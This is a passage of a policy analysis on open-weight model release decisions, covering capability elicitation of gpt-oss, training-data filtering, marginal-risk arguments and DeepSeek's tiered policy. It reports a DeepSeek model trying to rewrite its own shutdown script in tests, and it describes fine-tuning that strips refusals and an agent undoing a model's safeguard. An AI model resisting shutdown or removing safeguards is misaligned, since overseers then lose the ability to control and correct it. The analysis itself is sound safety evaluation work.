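More attempts did raise the score, though slowly. To estimate how many an attacker would need, Wallace and colleagues adapted the formula for independent attempts:

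1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The new exponent, α, accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 20 attempts are equivalent to 20^0.5, or about 4.5, independent attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would then have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 64% if the attempts were independent.

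The formula fitted to the professional challenges gave an estimate of 367 attempts to solve 75% of them. Wallace and colleagues think this is feasible for a well-funded attacker who works offline, for example by searching published code for flaws. Needing that many attempts on a live system would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The company also answered no to the second question, because on most of the biology tests at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. That answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI had at first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing and were competitive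 with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR (2025) published its account in October. Its recommendations were limited to better elicitation or additional tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the research paper but did not change its conclusions.

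METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. It judges that OpenAI carried out five of the six and part of the other.

| High-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed faults that had made scores too high, then retested every model |
| Train on biology data that more closely resembles ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with inserted errors |
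| Show how scores change with more computing power per question | Published the results |
| State what budget, skill and data the attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported scores for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Publish and justify clear criteria for the High level | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

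OpenAI counts nine of the 17 outside suggestions as adopted, while METR's breakdown adds up to eight. OpenAI turned down a suggestion to use a stronger scaffold for all the tests, from which it expected little gain.

ProtocolQA got so much attention because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, a model close to the High threshold, had not beaten the expert baseline. A model's classification might therefore depend largely on that one score. If fine-tuning had lifted gpt-oss past the experts on ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have had much more trouble defending the release. The company added a second test, TroubleshootingBench, for this study, and o3 and gpt-oss both fell short of experts on it as well.

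The unpublished criteria are a more serious problem. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore see M, the measured scores, but cannot calculate the safety margin, L(0) − M. METR suggests that a developer could show its concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

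### Other developers

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public documents of other open-weight developers in 2025. They found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested models with the safeguards removed, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab applied part of OpenAI's procedure to Inkling. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested them, but its published account describes no further training to make them better at biology or hacking. Leaving out such training may make little difference, since OpenAI's gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and adding a browser. It matters more if a developer has specialist data that could teach the model something new.

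### From one laboratory's result to everyone's

The gpt-oss tests established that one team, in the summer of 2025, did not get the model to High. For the release to stay safe, nobody else may manage it either, for as long as people use the weights. To get from OpenAI's result to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. OpenAI got about as much out of gpt-oss as anyone could have at the time.
2. The test tasks measured the ability that the High threshold describes.
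3. The scores were below the threshold by more than the tests' margin of error.
4. Nobody will get much more out of the same weights later.

A developer that publishes weights because of such tests relies on all four premises. Wallace and colleagues do not claim that all four are true. They describe their results as noisy, and the model card calls the hacking scores probable lower bounds.

**The best anyone could do at the time.** OpenAI had some of the best training methods in the world, and its assumed budget was generous. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $4.50 an hour, the most that Wei and colleagues' attacker would have paid, that comes to about $9.5 million. A seven-figure budget could therefore buy anything from a tenth of the original computing power to roughly all of it. Someone with ten times more might do better to train a new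 model. (The seven figures describe the imagined attacker, and the paper gives no cost for OpenAI's own runs.)

Wallace and colleagues list several limits in their data and tools that may have kept them from reaching the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple. They did not divide tasks among several agents or combine gpt-oss with other models. They also did not put back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot supply.

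OpenAI's biology threshold is about help to novices, but the tests consisted of written questions. A model could answer them well and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory, especially a model like gpt-oss that cannot process images. It could also help in ways that no question covered. The tests might therefore overstate or understate the help a novice would get, and only an experiment with real novices would show which.

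The hacking tasks were also narrow. The training set had many cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, so the results show little about how well the model could learn to find unknown flaws in real software. Without help, every model scored zero on the emulated networks, so the test on them could not detect small improvements, such as a version of gpt-oss getting one step further into an attack.

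OpenAI's argument leaves some margin below the High threshold in cybersecurity, because it had judged o3 to be well below High and gpt-oss did no better than o3. The margin is much smaller in biology. METR calls o3 close to the threshold, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3 in SecureBio's tests, and some of the scores have margins of error several points wide. OpenAI had already begun to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025. A model rated below o3 in biology might have a margin of only a few points.

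OpenAI gave gpt-oss the most intensive training it could and did not do the same for o3. The comparison therefore probably overstates gpt-oss's capability relative to o3, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But the result still depends on o3 being classified correctly, and OpenAI has not published its criteria for that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for more conservative capability triggers before an open release than for a hosted model. Releasing an open model that matches one already close to the threshold is hard to reconcile with that advice.

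The premise about what happens later has the least support, because no test in 2025 could include the methods of 2027. Two of OpenAI's negative findings also look likely to become outdated quickly. First, supervised fine-tuning added little when the examples came from a forerunner of o3, a model not far ahead of gpt-oss. Much stronger models could now supply better examples, and some of them have open weights and no reliable refusals. Second, the tested model's main failings in hacking, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, are the kind that developers have since reduced with more reinforcement learning.

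There are also limits on how much further fine-tuning could improve gpt-oss. OpenAI had trained it heavily with reinforcement learning before release, which probably used up the easiest gains. The model is also small, using only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI attributes its poor scores on factual questions to smaller models knowing less about the world, though a browser makes up for some of that. The 2025 results don't show how much more the model could improve, but repeating the same fine-tuning on the same weights with current methods would measure this directly.

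### Whether attackers can match a leading laboratory

Developers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that hardly anyone can do what OpenAI did. Its researchers had a training system that few companies could match and biological data they had built with specialists. Wallace and colleagues note that just assembling some of that data probably took more expertise than a novice has. If a team like that could not get gpt-oss to High, a small group with rented chips was unlikely to do so in 2025. The test probably overstated what most would-be attackers could achieve at the time.

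The reply works less well for people who mean no harm. A company could retrain the model for legitimate biological work and publish the result, which novices could then use. Wallace and colleagues accept that harmless fine-tuning could produce dangerous skill as a by-product. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that releases its weights after major retraining, and notes that this falls outside the threat model it reviewed. Such a firm could have less computing power than OpenAI but far better biological data.

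Fine-tuning also requires less skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a small case study in which someone used a coding agent to fine-tune a specialised biological model and undo one of its safeguards in a single weekend. The agent never refused. GovAI calls the person a non-expert in biology, which leaves open how much programming skill the work required. The model handled genetic data and worked differently from gpt-oss, so the case doesn't show how dangerous a language model could become. But it suggests that not knowing how to fine-tune will hold back fewer people.

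A leading laboratory's advantage also shrinks over time. Someone working with the weights years later will have cheaper chips and published methods that OpenAI did not have in August 2025. The advantage therefore justifies a good deal of confidence in the test results for the first months after a release and steadily less after that, although by then an attacker may prefer a newer model.

Wallace and colleagues write that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the High threshold. A developer that ran the same experiment on such a model would have no case for releasing it, unless the developer could prevent users from training it towards dangerous tasks.

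## Leaving dangerous ability out of a model, and whether it stays out

One way to stop users from training a model towards dangerous tasks is to release a model with less of the relevant knowledge. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. The developer later trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but whatever it learned about pathogens or software flaws is still in the weights. Training on a few dozen examples can undo the refusals because it only has to change how the model responds.

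Refusal training therefore lowers M for anyone who tests the model as shipped, but it barely affects A(0), the reachable capability on release day. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data does lower A(0). To restore the ability, someone has to supply the missing material, so the ability stays out only as long as that is difficult.

Developers have also tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning, but *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that such defences mostly delay an attacker and wear away as training continues.

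### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without dangerous material is harder to make dangerous later. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some of them, an automatic filter first removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

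The filtered models did little better than random guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still scored well below the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

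Three hundred million tokens is roughly the text of 2,500 books, but training on it is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about nine hours for this. At $4.50 an hour, that would cost around $40, close to the $36 that Wei and colleagues allowed their attacker. Collecting the text is harder. If the removed documents came from the public web, they are still there, and anyone who can build a filter to remove them could use it to collect them instead.

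The experiment has two limits that matter for current releases. First, its models were tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. A model that size, trained on a great deal of ordinary biology, might work out some of what a filter had removed. Second, like OpenAI's biology tests, the experiment relied on written questions rather than tests with novices in a laboratory.

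OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did not use the biological documents that the company had filtered from the training data, so it did not include the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran.

### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

In October 2026, Moonshot tried something similar for hacking, on a model that nearly matched the best hosted ones at programming. According to Kimi's launch post, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with far more post-training. During that training, it kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

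According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in the text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement-learning exercises. For the open release, the company removed both and kept the general programming work. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim sets a relative threshold.

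Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts, using an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The software's usual protections are switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

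| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. But scores near the top of a test can hide a real difference in ability, and the cuts look more effective when measured by failures. The released model fails 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% it would have failed without the cuts.

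Another way to judge the cuts is to ask how many extra attempts an attacker would need to make up for them. Wallace and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts gives a rough answer if every task is equally hard. To fail on only 9.5% of tasks instead of 19%, the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts by

(ln 0.095 / ln 0.19)^(1/α) ≈ 1.42^(1/α)

If the attempts are independent, α is 1 and the number of attempts needed rises from three to between four and five. If α is 0.5 because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, the number rises to about six. The true number is probably higher, since there may be tasks that the released model never solves, but doubling the number of attempts takes little extra effort for someone who can practise on a private copy of the target software.

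Moonshot also started from a less favourable position than O'Brien and colleagues, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and inherited what K3 had learned about security. The cuts withheld further security training from a model that could already solve a third of the tasks.

Nobody outside Moonshot had verified these results when the company announced them, but outside tests of K3 had already provided a baseline. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI centre, CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute ran those tests. In the Institute's 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

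The same test on K3.1 Pro would measure how far it can get in breaking into a network, which Moonshot's figures leave out. Breaking in takes working exploits, but also planning and persistence, both of which the extra reinforcement learning probably improved. So K3.1 Pro could get further than K3 even if the cuts made it worse at writing exploits than it would have been without them.

### Tencent's defensive training

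Tencent, the maker of WeChat, announced its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company filtered out training data on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses). It kept data on defensive tasks, including finding and helping to fix software flaws.

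Tencent's own security staff found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026). They also concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. Tencent (2026) planned to publish the weights and system cards, which describe a model's tests, in the following days.

The announced result is harder to interpret than Moonshot's because it doesn't include a comparison with an unfiltered version of Hy4. A model can pass such a test because filtering worked, because it would have been weak at hacking even without filtering, or because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Each explanation leads to a different expectation about what fine-tuning could add.

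### Skills that come with programming

Five-sixths of K3.1 Pro's improvement remained after the cuts, most likely because exploiting a flaw is mainly programming. The model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, write something that triggers the fault, run it and adjust it when it fails. A model that repairs software does nearly the same things. Removing texts about exploits takes away known tricks and some practice, but a developer can't remove the rest of the ability without making the model worse at the work most customers want it for.

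Users can also give a model practice at hacking without finding the removed documents. Public databases of software flaws can supply the exercises, and a program can check whether an exploit worked. The training examples can come from the model itself. Wei and colleagues improved a model by training it on 33 of its own successful attempts.

This doesn't mean the skill is necessarily easy to restore, as OpenAI's small gains with gpt-oss showed. But Moonshot's unfiltered version shows that security training could still raise K3.1 Pro's score by about ten points, at least when its developer does the training.

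Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, such as which changes to a pathogen have which effects. A model cannot work out many of these facts from skill at ordinary programming or chemistry, and a filter can often recognise the documents that contain them. But biology also requires practical skills. Troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure, for example, draws on general experience of laboratory work, and removing all of that from the training data would ruin the model for legitimate biologists. Thinking Machines Lab likewise limits its hopes for filtering to dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and calls even this an open research question.

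### Knowledge the user brings

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a user can supply the missing facts without training the model. They got better protection by combining filtering with circuit-breaking, a kind of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a dangerous subject. No defence they tried held against every attack.

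Newer models can take in far more text at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, about eight books' worth. A model with a web browser can also search for the filtered material, and browsing accounted for much of the gain when OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biology. If the filter removed only public web pages, such a model may be able to look up much of what it never learned.

Looking information up is still less effective than having it in the model. The information has to be available somewhere, and either the user or the model has to pick out what is relevant. A model without the background may accept a wrong instruction that a better-informed one would flag. Searching also makes some of the activity easier to detect, since a search engine or scientific publisher may keep a record of requests. An attacker can get around this by downloading a large collection of papers in advance, but that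 takes more preparation than typing a question.

If one developer filters its training data and a competitor publishes an equally capable open-weight model without filtering, an attacker can use the competitor's model. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already did better than the released K3.1 Pro. Filtering by one company makes the most difference when its model would otherwise be the strongest available.

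### What defenders lose

People who protect software use many of the same abilities as those who attack it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own programs, including old systems that rarely get any attention. Security teams also write exploits to confirm that a reported flaw is real and to decide what to fix first. A filter that removed the ability completely would take it away from these defenders too. Defenders who use K3.1 Pro have lost fairly little of the ability, for the same reason that attackers have.

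Tencent tried to separate defensive from offensive use by teaching Hy4 to find and fix flaws but not to exploit them. This may help against attackers who can't write exploits. But for skilled attackers, finding the flaw is often the hard part, and Hy4 is still trained to do that. China proposed more cautious draft export controls in the week before Moonshot's launch. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and also restrict tools that help people discover vulnerabilities.

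A developer can reduce the loss by publishing the filtered weights and keeping a more capable version on its own servers for vetted defenders. Thinking Machines Lab proposes monitored access and vetting as steps towards an open release, but they would also work permanently alongside one. However, many of the organisations Moonshot has in mind want open weights because they can't send their code to another company's servers, or can't afford to.

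The tradeoff is easier to accept in biology. Far fewer people need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous than need to test software, and the people who need it usually have colleagues, papers and laboratories. They can also put documents into the prompt. An attacker can do the same, but is less able to choose the right ones.

### How to count omission in a safety margin

The unfiltered version of a model is a better guide to what determined users might eventually recover than the filtered version, though developers will be tempted to treat the filtered version's lower score as permanent. Suppose a developer had set a threshold of 85% on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro would score four points below the threshold, and the unfiltered version would score more than five points above it. K3.1 Pro would stay below the threshold only if users restored less than half of the ability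 that filtering removed.

For hacking, filtering is a weak basis for the irreversible decision to release a model's weights. The cuts left most of the ability in place, extra attempts make up for some of the loss, and users can rebuild the training exercises from publicly known software flaws. Filtering might cause a delay of months, which could be useful if defenders use the time to patch, but Moonshot's results give no reason to expect a permanent limit.

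The case for filtering is stronger in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models remained behind unfiltered ones after far more fine-tuning than it takes to remove refusals. Filtering would also hold back a novice who downloads a model and asks it questions, the kind of user OpenAI's High threshold describes. It offers less protection against a specialised team with its own data, or when a company retrains the model for legitimate research and publishes the result.

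Developers can measure much of this before release. A developer that has filtered its data already holds the documents an attacker would need to collect. It can fine-tune a copy of the filtered model on increasing amounts of those documents, give it a browser, and record how much training it needs to cross the threshold. If an afternoon of training on a rented chip is enough, the developer should judge the release by the unfiltered model's score.

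## Thresholds defined by comparison with other models

Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not extend the frontier of what attackers can do. Whether Moonshot succeeded depends on which models K3.1 Pro is compared with. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did slightly better on Moonshot's test. If the older Kimi K3 had been the strongest open model at the time, releasing the same weights would have raised the frontier by almost 48 points.

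Relative thresholds like this one depend on a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. A developer can admit that its model is dangerous and still argue that publishing it adds little risk.

### The marginal-risk argument

A group of researchers, many of them at Stanford and Princeton, put this idea at the centre of the debate about open models. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk the critical question and found little evidence about it. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure with six steps:

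1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Estimate how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second step matters because a model's answers can look alarming on their own. Open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can a web search. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an MIT study as a cautionary tale about leaving out such comparisons.

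Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier misuse studies and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six may still be correct, but on their own they do not show that open models add risk, and a lack of evidence does not rule that risk out.

To justify a release on these grounds, a developer needs an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with similar dangerous abilities is already available.
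2. People who would misuse the new model would otherwise use the existing one.
3. Publishing the new model therefore adds little harm.

Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to test this argument, but they do not claim that the argument always succeeds. They also warn that their procedure cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

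### Whether a similar model is already available

Two models can get the same score on a hacking test but differ in which languages they handle, whether they can read images, or how much they would gain from further training. Testers may also work harder on one model than on the other. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it fine-tuned only gpt-oss, which probably made the release look more significant than it was. A developer that fine-tuned only the other models would make its own release look less dangerous than it is.

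Small differences are hard to measure because both scores contain errors. If each has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

A candidate that measures 3 points below the best open model could well be its equal.

A hosted model is harder to misuse than an open-weight model with the same ability, because it may refuse requests and its developer can block misuse. Publishing weights that match a hosted model can therefore add a lot of risk even though the ability isn't new. Kapoor and colleagues accept hosted models as a baseline but warn against assuming that their safeguards work, since users sometimes get around them.

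A judgement about how much risk open models add can also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, and knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used one for this. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Thinking Machines Lab recounts that by April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. The 2024 judgement can't be applied to an open model with that ability.

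### Whether misusers would use it instead

The clearest case against the second premise is sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older machine-learning methods to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models added considerable risk even though these tools were already available. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and then share it. People who had not been using the older tools because they lacked the skill could use the shared model much more easily than Photoshop.

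Cost can have the same effect. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, $1,000 would pay for 21 full-length runs with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two models are not equally capable, but a comparison based only on test scores would miss this difference in price. An attacker who needs many attempts has good reason to switch to a new model if it matches an old one's score at a fortieth of the price.

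How easily a model can be customised also matters. Hosted services that permit fine-tuning do so on the developer's terms, whereas anyone with the weights can choose the data and the method. Few people could afford to retrain an open model as large as Kimi K3, but many more teams could afford to retrain a much smaller one with the same score, and their training might then make it much more capable than K3.

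Trust in the supplier probably also affects which models people use. Someone planning a crime has reason to avoid a hosted service that keeps records, and running a model locally removes that worry. A government hacking unit might refuse to run weights from a rival country in case they contain hidden behaviour it can't detect. For that unit, a similar model from a supplier it trusts would be a gain. It is hard to know how many misusers think this way.

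The argument can also fail when several developers use it at once. Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month and each expects the other to publish. Each can say that withholding its own model would prevent nothing, but if both publish, the public has dangerous open models that it did not have before.

### The decision to release Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab tried to address some of these problems when it published Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models at the time, so the lab mainly compared them with existing open-weight models. In its account of 31 July 2026, the lab called a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous ability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its capacity for customisation or its accessibility could make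 harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use, which bears directly on whether misusers would switch to it.

The lab's internal tests had three parts. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

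Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three parts of the internal testing. The lab concluded from these results, the outside tests and the fine-tuning study that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The internal results support a conclusion about added risk, but they don't show how dangerous the other models are. If those models already gave novices serious help with a weapon, a model with similar results would too.

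The lab also asks whether the world is ready for a release, for instance whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. A developer could decide the world is not ready even if a similar model were already available.

### What other developers compare with

Many developers use comparisons in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the baselines its members used. Some of these frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

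| Developer | What it compared a model with |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | A fixed baseline from 2023, when first assessing a model's risk |
| Google | Other widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, when adjusting its security levels |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other advanced models |
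| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |

OpenAI, too, can relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Of the baselines in the table, only Anthropic's stays the same as other models improve. As an unusual precaution, Google counts the comparison only if the other models have a clean record. But a clean record is weak evidence in the first months after release, because misuse takes time and investigators may never trace it to a particular model.

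### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek used comparisons to sort its open releases into tiers. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page policy summary describing what 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) calls an internal framework, meant to be workable and able to evolve. DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights and named four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems.

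Under the policy, DeepSeek compares a candidate model with the strongest open-weight model available and with a set of frontier models, which ChinaTechNews describes as the leading closed models accessible through an API. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek makes these comparisons separately for each area of risk and doesn't use an overall ranking. A model that is mediocre on average can therefore still reach the highest tier in one area, such as hacking.

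The fullest account of the requirements comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | The candidate's level in one area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference set | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
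| L3 | At or above the frontier reference set | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which the company records internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek's red lines mark risks that it will not accept. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains that DeepSeek took them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Five kinds of red line cover the four areas, and each analysis considers where the model would operate, where the threat comes from and which abilities would make the harm possible. If an L3 model has no recorded margin below the red line, DeepSeek may not publish its weights.

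At L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer safeguards that still work after release. It therefore can't rely mainly on filters that run on its own servers, since these don't come with the weights. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that, for the same reason, every model DeepSeek intends to publish has to go through tests in all four areas without these filters.

In a test that Concordia AI ran shortly before the policy appeared, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. But switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and these can hide what a model knows, as they did with gpt-oss. A test that only removes the filters could therefore put a model in too low a tier.

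DeepSeek also assesses what a model tends to do. 刘 explains that the company distinguishes between models that can deceive people and are inclined to, and models that can but aren't. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for published weights, since users can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning.

For each kind of harm, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. The marginal contribution is what that release adds, and the cumulative contribution is presumably what a series of releases adds in total, though it has no stated definition, starting date or limit.

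If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). An ethics committee oversees this process, with at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal and product. ChinaTechNews adds that testing teams must be independent of those that manage releases. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. It also hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models, so outsiders may be unable to check the most important step.

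It is unclear whether the policy still applies. On 4 December, 观察者网 reported that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, and described its contents from copies that users had saved. ChinaTechNews later wrote about the policy as if it were in force and did not mention the removal. By 5 December, no outlet appears to have explained the removal or reported that the document was back online. DeepSeek may have dropped the policy or only taken the file down to correct it.

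### One model in three tiers

A hypothetical case shows how the tiers work over time. A developer with DeepSeek's rules has a model that scores 55 for hacking on a made-up scale. It keeps the weights private and reassesses the model every year, while other companies release stronger models.

| Assessment | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference set | Tier of the model that scores 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
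| First | 40 | 50 | L3 |
| A year later | 50 | 62 | L2 |
| Two years later | 60 | 70 | L1 |

In symbols, let O(t) be the score of the strongest open-weight model at date t and F(t) the score of the frontier set. A model that scores s is

- L1 if s < O(t)
- L2 if O(t) ≤ s < F(t)
- L3 if s ≥ F(t)

The model faces less scrutiny over two years, although its score and the red lines stay the same. At the first assessment, the developer has to show a safety margin. A year later, the developer still needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. After two years, the ordinary assessment is enough.

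Suppose the red line in hacking is equivalent to a score of 52. The model is three points over it, so the first two analyses should both stop the release. The model is still over the line at the third assessment, but the rules no longer require a red-line analysis. The developer could publish the weights without having moved the red line or shown that the model was below it. DeepSeek's policy forbids any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so assessors might still catch the problem in the ordinary assessment, but only if they look for it.

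This can happen only if an open model is already over the red line, here the one that scores 60. A company that followed DeepSeek's rules should not have published that model, so it probably came from one with laxer rules. The developer can now use the marginal-risk argument, though the same doubts apply about whether its model and the one that scores 60 are really substitutes.

A red-line analysis can have a different result even if the line stays the same, for instance once defenders have patched the flaws that made a score of 55 dangerous. The developer would then have a good reason to publish the model at the second assessment, whatever its tier.

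The open-weight reference can almost never fall, because nobody can recall published weights. It can rise without a new release if users find ways to draw more capability from existing weights. The frontier reference can fall if a company withdraws a hosted model.

A model's level also depends on the gap between the two references. If open models caught up with the frontier set, L2 would disappear, and any model that matched the best open one would be L3. DeepSeek's rules are therefore strictest for the leading open-weight models when open models are closest to the frontier.

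### How small steps add up

A simpler relative rule might let a developer publish any model that exceeds the best open one by no more than 2 points. Suppose that the best open model scores 40 and that each new release uses the full allowance. After n releases, the best open model scores

40 + 2n

The tenth release brings it to 60. Every developer followed the rule and could truthfully report a marginal contribution of 2 points, but together the ten releases added 20. If severe harm becomes possible at 52, the sixth release reaches that level, but nothing in the rule distinguishes that release from the fifth or the seventh.

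The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Several models each add a small risk that stays within the limit, and these risks compound into a large one. The Forum also points out that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone else. A single release at 60 would raise the baseline as much as the careful developers did in ten steps.

Equal increases in score may also lead to unequal increases in harm. Suppose every 2 points doubled the number of people able to carry out a certain attack. Ten releases, each scoring 2 points higher than the last, would then raise that number from 10 to 10,240. The first release would add 10 people and the last would add 5,120, but a limit of 2 points would treat both releases the same.

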